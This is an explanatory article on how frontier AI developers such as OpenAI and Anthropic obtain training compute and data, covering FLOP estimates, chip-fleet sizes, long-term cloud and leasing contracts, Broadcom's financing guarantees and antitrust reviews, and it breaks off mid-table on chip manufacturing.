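# How frontier AI developers acquire compute and training data, and how that acquisition is regulated

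## What does a frontier AI developer need, and how much of it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The largest American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI arm of the rocket company SpaceX. Their models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers find useful values for these parameters by working through an enormous stock of examples. Training therefore takes data, which supplies the examples, and compute, which means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. Developers need still more compute to run the trained models for customers.

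### Training a model and serving it

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training on text. The developer splits text into tokens, short pieces that average roughly three-quarters of an English word, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly to reduce them. Over trillions of tokens, the model acquires grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning ability.

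The cost of pretraining follows almost directly from the size of the model and the size of the dataset. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Predicting a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Hence the usual approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

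Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model whose details Meta published, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with Meta's own figure. (Many newer models activate only part of the network for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.)

A modern text dataset contains on the order of 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as 100 million long books, though developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish the size of theirs. Most of the text comes from web pages. Developers add books, academic papers and computer code, plus images, audio and video for models that handle those.

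Later stages of training use much less data, but that data is more expensive. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, or compare two answers and mark the better one. Specialists also write hard problems with checkable solutions for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. To train agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, developers build practice environments, such as a code repository with tests that a correct change must pass. Most of the compute here goes to generating the attempts, since one attempt at a long task can run to many thousands of tokens. Developers also train on model-written text, including the outputs of a stronger model, a practice known as distillation.

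Running a finished model is called serving, or inference. It needs only the prediction part of the training arithmetic, about two FLOP per active parameter per token, but the developer has to repeat that arithmetic for every token of every customer's request.

### From chips to FLOP, and from gigawatts to chips

Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second, and the rating depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the industry's standard for comparison, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. On the 16-bit numbers that developers have usually trained with, it performs half as many, or nearly 10¹⁵. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, compares fleets of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's 8-bit rating by the H100's. Its *AI Chip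 Users Documentation* (2026) lists Amazon's Trainium2, which performs 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at about 0.66 H100e and Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2.53.

To turn a number of chips into the size of a training run, multiply the chips by their speed, by the time, and by utilization, the fraction of the rated speed that the run achieves. Take 100,000 H100s, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35 percent utilization:

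100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about seven times the compute of Llama 3 405B. The 35 percent utilization is an assumption. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and large clusters lose hours to breakdowns. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3, not counting breakdowns. At 50 percent, the same cluster would deliver 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Mistakenly using the chips' 8-bit rating at 35 percent would give 5.4 × 10²⁶. These choices matter wherever a law imposes duties based on training FLOP.

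The third unit, the gigawatt of capacity, measures the electric power a data center can draw. IT power covers only the computers, while facility power adds cooling and electrical losses, which Epoch AI assumes raise the total by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch estimates that an H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power, including servers and networking, so the cluster in the example would draw about 145 megawatts. A gigawatt of IT power would run about 690,000 H100s. The same gigawatt would run about 1.2 million H100e of GB200s, which do more work per watt.

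### How much compute each developer has

OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity year by year. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), 1.9 gigawatts could power about 1.5 million average American homes.

To convert that figure into chips, Epoch AI first allows for rounding and for a 10 percent chance that OpenAI was quoting facility power, which leaves a central estimate of 1,950 megawatts of IT power. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips on long contracts and in 2025 used almost only Nvidia chips. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's new megawatts went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, with a lag of about a quarter for installation. Dividing by the power each type of chip needs gives 1.74 million H100e at the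 end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. The result, 1.64 million, is close to the first method's. The methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the first gives 384,000 and the second 506,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and a little over threefold by the second. Epoch AI prefers the first because it relies on OpenAI's own disclosure.

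Anthropic has published nothing comparable, and the estimate of its growth is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, based on press reports of cloud spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year and an assumed price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. For the end of 2025, it relied on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. About half of that was probably Trainium2, which does less work per watt, and the estimate came to 1.19 million H100e.

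The rise is nearly sixfold in a year, but the two intervals are consistent with anything from a threefold to a twelvefold rise. The evidence is also mixed, since Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, while the memo put its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, might explain the difference. The claim that Anthropic passed a million H100e is better supported than the exact figure, because one Amazon campus in Indiana that serves it already held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2.

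| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main basis for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity disclosed by OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
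| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | Chip counts at its Memphis data centers |

The Google and Meta rows are the least certain, because both parent companies own far more chips than their AI labs use, and neither says how it divides them. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the share used by Meta's lab, 33 to 80 percent, "pretty rough". All five rows measure the chips a developer has available, whether or not they are in use. OpenAI's row probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers, which could raise the figure by up to a quarter. The leading Chinese developers do not appear because Epoch AI (2026) started with the American industry, which it knows best.

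### The developers' share of the world's AI compute

Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the operating stock, and the five developers together probably used less than half. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million.

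The rest goes to many other users. Meta and Google run large neural networks that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of other customers, and smaller developers serve their own models.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably rising. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while OpenAI's has grown roughly fourfold. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. They would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

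Figures for 2026 are patchier, and most are in dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 was $50 billion, about triple its 2025 bill. In May, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI inferred from this another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e, which would put OpenAI near 7 million.

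A developer's capacity can now shrink because it has rented some of it to a competitor. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis by the middle of the year, but it had rented all of its first data center there, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. It also rented Anthropic part of the second, and Google was to rent about 280,000 more from October.

### Research or customers?

Developers use the same pool of chips to build the next model and to serve the current one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, whereas research and training took the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The FLOP count of a published model therefore covers only a fraction of the compute used to develop it.

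The best evidence on the split comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, a document companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, which accounts for at most 27 percent of the compute bill. Anthropic did not break down the remainder, but Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), estimated that free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, took no more than $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The published accounts do not show how much of this was the company's own use.

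A year earlier, serving customers had accounted for up to 44 percent of a much smaller bill of $2.33 billion. Revenue grew fourteenfold between the two half-years, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Greater efficiency must explain part of that difference. A compute shortage may also have held serving costs down, since Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had.

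H100e is also a poor measure of the capacity to serve customers. To answer requests, a chip has to hold the model and each long conversation in memory and move that data quickly, and the 8-bit speed rating ignores memory. Epoch AI has a separate index that estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when agents work with long contexts. A summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. By this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do the work of eight H200s, the chips that immediately succeeded the H100. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput, so these figures describe potential capacity.

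Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half of the year. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. The growth in spending overstates the growth in chips, though, because about $5 billion of that quarter's capacity came through short-term commitments. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), these cost Anthropic significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements.

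## How do developers get computing capacity they do not own?

Anthropic's short-term purchases were a stopgap. Most of the capacity it uses comes from contracts it signed 12 to 18 months earlier, and its largest contracts run for years. OpenAI buys capacity in much the same way. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI do not need to buy this way, because each belongs to a company that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips.

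For those three, the parent's managers divide the chips between the lab and the company's other uses. The lab doesn't have to convince lenders that its business is sound, because the parent pays out of its own profits or borrows in its own name. But the lab has a weaker claim on the chips than a contract would give it. For example, SpaceX could rent its first Memphis data center to Anthropic, although its own lab competes with Anthropic.

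Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the cash and borrowing history to buy chips and build data centers, while younger companies have to rely on someone else's, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*, a New York Times account of Anthropic's search for compute.

### Ways to rent, lease and buy

The biggest sellers of computing capacity are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They are hyperscalers, very large companies that own their data centers. Meta is usually counted as a hyperscaler too, but it builds mainly for its own use. A developer usually buys from the four sellers through a take-or-pay commitment, a contract that requires a minimum payment whether or not the developer uses the capacity. The cloud company orders the chips, finds a site with power and keeps the machines running. The minimum payment gives it some assurance that the customer will still be paying when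 the data center is ready.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Muppidi and Huang explain that Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of customers, whereas neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners already have land and power connections, so they can bring machines online sooner.

A developer can also lease chips without a cloud service. Banks and investment firms set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to borrow money, buy specific assets such as chips, and lease them out. Two such vehicles, with about $98 billion of combined financing, are buying chips for Anthropic. Direct purchase is rarer among developers without a wealthy parent company. Among Anthropic's large contracts, the closest to a direct purchase is a hardware supply agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics processors (GPUs), the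 chips most developers use for training.

Developers that lease or buy chips also need data centers to house them, and they often write the specifications for a site that another company builds and owns. Anthropic signed a $50 billion agreement of this kind with Fluidstack, a neocloud, in November 2025 for data centers in Texas and New York. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, uses the filings of Anthropic's suppliers to identify other arrangements, including a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic told investors that it was moving away from buying only cloud services and toward dedicated data centers and chips it leases directly.

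However it buys computing capacity, a developer has to commit long before it knows how much it will need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the risks at a conference in December 2025: a developer that buys too little loses customers to competitors, and one that buys too much may not earn enough to pay for it. Amodei said Anthropic planned around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. That caution is one likely reason the company ran short in 2026 and had to pay more for short-term capacity.

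### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented in the industry because its prospectus describes them. The company published its registration statement, the legal filing that contains the prospectus, on October 26, 2026, and amended it three times before its shares began trading on November 19. The table uses the terms Tom's Hardware compiled from the October version, except for Google's minimum, which has since risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). TPUs are Google's AI chips, which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. A "material breach" is a serious failure to perform, and it frees Anthropic only if the supplier does not fix it.

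| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for Amazon's material breach |
| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for Google's material breach |
| Broadcom | TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases; some capacity in 2026, more from 2027 | Only on default |
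| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Microsoft's material breach, or for capacity it fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | Up to about $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Missed delivery or availability targets, or material breach |
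| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure a building in time; otherwise missed milestones or material breach |
| AMD | Instinct MI450 GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion; no fixed sum | First capacity in 2027 | Only for AMD's material breach |

These amounts are different kinds of figure, though news reports often add them together. The figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion, are the minimum Anthropic must spend. The Broadcom figure is rent on particular machines and is almost as firm.

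The SpaceXAI and Nscale figures are upper limits. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which SpaceXAI expected to reach in December 2026. After the initial periods, Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice and owe roughly $9 billion more, a small part of the reported $120.5 billion. Nscale bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

Anthropic's total also combines firm commitments with ones that can be cancelled or may not take effect. The November 10 amendment lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. The version from eight days earlier listed $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to unmet conditions, such as securing financing, completing buildings or getting regulatory approval. The SpaceXAI rental and the conditional part of the Lambda contract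 probably account for most of that $213.8 billion. The remaining commitments in that version, about $682 billion, were subject to neither termination rights nor unmet conditions.

The total also excludes agreements without a fixed dollar commitment, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion. Nearly all of this must be the AMD agreement and the further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic's arrangements therefore total about $680 billion if one counts only firm obligations, or more than $1 trillion if one counts everything.

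Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 30, 2027, and $451.6 billion, about half the total, by the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so its commitments for the coming year are slightly larger than its current revenue and nearly double its current compute spending.

### How a minimum works

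According to Mint, the central clause of Anthropic's contract with Amazon is a true-up, which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if its spending falls below the committed amount. If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of the $110 billion in services it committed to buy by April 2036, it would owe Amazon the other $30 billion. It would then have paid 37.5 percent more than the agreed price for the computing it bought. Anthropic's contract with Google has a similar clause.

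A clause like this changes the developer's behavior well before 2036. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, another hour on Amazon's chips costs it nothing extra, because it must pay for that hour anyway. A competing cloud company with a cheaper or faster chip therefore has to compete with an extra cost of zero. Because Anthropic has already promised business to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, total demand has to grow a good deal before a new supplier can win any.

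It is harder to say whether Anthropic got a good price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the 33 exhibits attached to the registration statement and found that large parts of the commercial agreements were blacked out, including the price per group of chips and the units in which Anthropic and Amazon measure capacity. US securities rules allow a company to withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and they are not material to investors. Outsiders can therefore see that Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion, but not how many H100e it will receive for the money.

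### OpenAI's landlord

Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 and was for years its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies loosened that arrangement, leaving Microsoft a right of first refusal on new capacity. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right, and in exchange OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The loosening came on the same day as the announcement of Stargate. At the White House, OpenAI, SoftBank (a Japanese investment company), Oracle and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment fund) presented Stargate as a new company that would spend $500 billion over four years on data centers in the United States. SoftBank was to handle the finances and OpenAI the operations. But according to press reports in early 2026, the company had hired no staff and was developing none of the sites. Stargate is now OpenAI's name for a collection of separate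 contracts, most of the early ones with Oracle.

At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its financial partners built the data center and own it. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years, buys the Nvidia chips for them, and rents the computing to OpenAI. Lenders preferred this arrangement. A bank that finances a data center is repaid from the rent over more years than any forecast of AI demand can cover, so it cares most about who has promised to pay. Oracle had decades of profits and an investment-grade credit rating, while OpenAI was losing money, had no rating, and found lenders reluctant when it looked into financing data centers itself.

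Oracle bears the risk that OpenAI will stop paying before Oracle's data center leases end. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion, runs for about five years from 2027. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers and with terms of 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI leaves after five years, or fails before then, Oracle still owes the rent, and its shareholders and bondholders take the loss unless it finds another tenant.

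OpenAI has since run into the same difficulty with a chip it is designing with Broadcom. The financier again wanted a contract with a stronger company than OpenAI. Broadcom was to finance about $18 billion of the work, but The Information reported that it would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40 percent of the chips.

OpenAI's public spending commitments total more than $730 billion. Besides those to Oracle and Microsoft, they include about $138 billion to Amazon, about $22 billion to CoreWeave, and more than $20 billion to Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips. The Decoder reports that the Amazon commitment recently grew by $100 billion. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so the commitments equal more than 14 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments equals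 about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI's filing for a stock market listing is confidential. Its figures come from announcements and press reports, and outsiders can't tell which are minimums and which are maximums, as they can for Anthropic. Announced sums have also shrunk before. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but the following February it invested $30 billion.

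### Broadcom's guarantee

Anthropic's lenders solved the problem of a young tenant differently. They asked the company that sells the chips to stand behind the loan.

Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced the larger of the two financings on the day Anthropic's filing became public. A new special-purpose vehicle will borrow $63 billion, buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, whose holders are repaid first if the vehicle has to sell the equipment. Holders of the second-lien debt are repaid next, and the investment firm Blackstone is the only lender committed to that debt so far. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times,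 puts the first-lien debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69 percent of the total.

Broadcom provides what it calls residual value support. If Anthropic stops paying rent and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom makes up the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of reporting by Fortune.

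Say that Anthropic defaults with $40 billion outstanding. Broadcom's guarantee reaches 72.5 percent of that, or $29 billion. If the chips resell for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion. The lenders collect $29 billion and lose $11 billion. Other resale prices give other divisions of the loss:

| Chips resell for | Broadcom pays | Lenders collect | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | Nothing | $35 billion | $5 billion |
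| $29 billion | Nothing | $29 billion | $11 billion |
| $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | $11 billion |
| $5 billion | $24 billion | $29 billion | $11 billion |

The lenders take the first losses, up to 27.5 percent of the debt, and Broadcom takes everything beyond that. If the $40 billion is still divided as it was at the start, the first-lien lenders hold $27.6 billion and Blackstone's layer holds $12.4 billion. The $29 billion that Broadcom covers repays the first-lien lenders in full, so the banks' part is close to a loan to Broadcom. The remaining $1.4 billion goes to Blackstone's layer, which bears the whole $11 billion loss.

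Broadcom's maximum liability under this deal is about $43 billion once the equipment is running. It also guarantees up to $29 billion under an earlier deal, in which Apollo and Blackstone financed $35 billion of chips for Anthropic. The credit rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time.

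Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom has little choice, because Nvidia also supports the financing of some of its large customers. Doing so is easier for Nvidia. Andrew Giudici of KBRA, another rating agency, pointed out that TPUs suit a narrower group of users than Nvidia's processors do and are therefore harder to lease to someone else. The formula makes Broadcom pay when that weakness matters most, because Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump in demand for AI, which would leave few buyers for hundreds of thousands of used TPUs.

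### Rent paid in notes

Broadcom has also agreed to accept convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, in place of some cash rent. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can pay quarterly lease fees with up to $42 billion of these notes, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion it owes on its Broadcom leases. The notes only replace rent, so Anthropic receives no cash from them.

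The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying in cash. A $1 billion note left outstanding for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate on new notes rises to 13 percent, at which $1 billion would grow to about $1.90 billion in five years. Broadcom can then also convert notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. A $1 billion note would convert into about $1.18 billion of stock, and the difference comes from existing shareholders through dilution.

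This is vendor financing, in which a seller lends its customer the means to buy. It lets Anthropic conserve cash in a bad year and still keep its chips, but it is expensive, and the price rises when Anthropic would need it. For Broadcom, the notes add to its exposure from the guarantees. The upper limits of all three total about $114 billion, though they would not all peak at once. By comparison, The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner* reports that Broadcom expects $58 billion of revenue from AI chips this year.

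Convertible notes also help explain Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026. About $94.3 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge, much of it from notes that Anthropic had issued to investors. The right to convert a note into shares becomes more valuable as the company's valuation rises, and accounting rules require the company to record the holder's gain as its own loss.

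### Where the losses would land

A take-or-pay clause protects a supplier if a customer needs less capacity than it agreed to buy, but is much less useful if the customer cannot pay. If Anthropic's revenue grew slowly but the company survived, its shareholders would bear the cost of unused capacity through true-up payments and rent on idle machines. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion and a private share sale another $26 billion. Together these would cover about a year and a half of commitments at the coming year's level. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September.

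If a developer failed outright, its suppliers would be left with chips, buildings and a claim in bankruptcy court. The Decoder cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together make up roughly half of the $2 trillion in future orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have reported. A cloud company could rent its machines to other customers, so it would lose less than the full value of the failed developer's orders. But the price of computing would probably be falling, and all four companies would be looking for new customers at once.

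Some of the risk is also moving to people who have never dealt with an AI company. According to The Daily Upside, the banks plan to sell the debt from the $63 billion deal on the bond markets next year. In Apollo's announcement of the earlier deal, Blackstone's president said the firm was supplying some of the financing through its credit and insurance business, which invests insurers' money, among other funds. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that supplier guarantees can make each loan safer for its lender while concentrating risk in the financial system. For example, lenders in both deals are relying on Broadcom as guarantor, and it would have to pay on both after the same default.

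### Suppliers as investors and rivals

Most of the companies in the table have also bought, or agreed to buy, a stake in Anthropic. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) reported in April that Google would invest $10 billion in cash and possibly another $30 billion later. The exhibits to the registration statement show that Google can make the later investment depend on revenue targets. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, according to Mint. It has an option to invest $20 billion more and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as new capacity reaches set milestones. AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock. Anthropic offered the $26 billion private sale to business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer.

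Critics call these deals circular because the money comes back to the investor as sales, and they are partly right. Muppidi and Huang report that Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and that Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services. A cloud company that funds its own sales this way reports growth that did not come from outside demand. But the recent contracts are too large for the investors' own money to explain most of the sales. Even if Google invests the full $40 billion, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are three times as large, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or other shareholders.

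Suppliers can also subsidize customers with stock. In October 2025 AMD in effect gave OpenAI a discount on its chips by granting it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a nominal price. OpenAI gains this right in steps, as it installs six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets.

Suppliers that invested in Anthropic have not gained formal control of it. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 percent, its shares have no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting Class N stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners". The shares gain a vote only if the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

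Anthropic also depends commercially on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report published by Hindustan Times. All three companies also develop models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favor their own models. Anthropic also told investors that its finances would suffer if a supplier reduced or repriced its compute.

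The take-or-pay contracts give Anthropic some protection because they also bind the supplier. Anthropic's position is weakest with SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. From early 2027 either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could withdraw computing worth about $3.1 billion a month.

### What competition authorities have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, FTC staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with others. The contracts required the developers to spend a large part of the invested money on the investor's cloud.

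The staff worried that such terms could make it costly for a developer to switch suppliers. They also thought the partnerships could restrict other companies' access to computing and skilled staff, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The study ended without a finding that any partnership had broken the law. The FTC opened a separate, broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. According to press reports, the agency was asking Microsoft's competitors about its cloud and AI products in early 2026.

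The companies replied that the partnerships created competition. Microsoft said its work with OpenAI had produced one of the world's most successful startups and set off a wave of investment. Amazon said it had no seat on Anthropic's board and no power over its decisions. Google noted that Anthropic was free to use other clouds and did.

Anthropic's supplier list supports Google's last point, and OpenAI now also buys from Microsoft's competitors, so exclusivity has mostly disappeared. The FTC staff's concern about switching costs has held up better, because $276.2 billion in minimum payments ties Anthropic to three cloud providers into the 2030s, even without an exclusivity clause.

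In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether it could review the deals as mergers. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were too small. Two months later it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, probably since 2019, but had not gone on to control it. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft's control in 2024 and then turned to exclusivity terms.

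The most direct threat to a partnership came from an antitrust case about internet search. After a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the US Department of Justice proposed in late 2024 that Google should have to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The court's decision on remedies that September did not require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

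Regulators reached these decisions before Anthropic signed most of the contracts in the table, and some of their reasoning is now out of date. Anthropic's British sales in 2024 fell below the threshold of £70 million, which Parliament has since raised to £100 million. With revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic almost certainly has British sales above both figures, so the CMA could not dismiss a new investment by Amazon on the same ground. It would have to decide whether a non-voting shareholder that is also a lender, landlord, distributor and competitor has material influence. Anthropic tells investors that these relationships have already drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more.

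## What limits how fast AI chips can be made?

In 2026, demand for AI chips ran far ahead of production. One sign is that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper processors, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as newer models arrive.

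Making AI chips takes six steps, and three or fewer companies do nearly all the work in four of them. The times below are rough figures for a single batch or order and exclude time spent waiting in a queue.

| Step | Who can do it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon and a few others | Two to three years |
| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced type | A year or more from order to delivery |
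| Fabrication | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | Three to five months |
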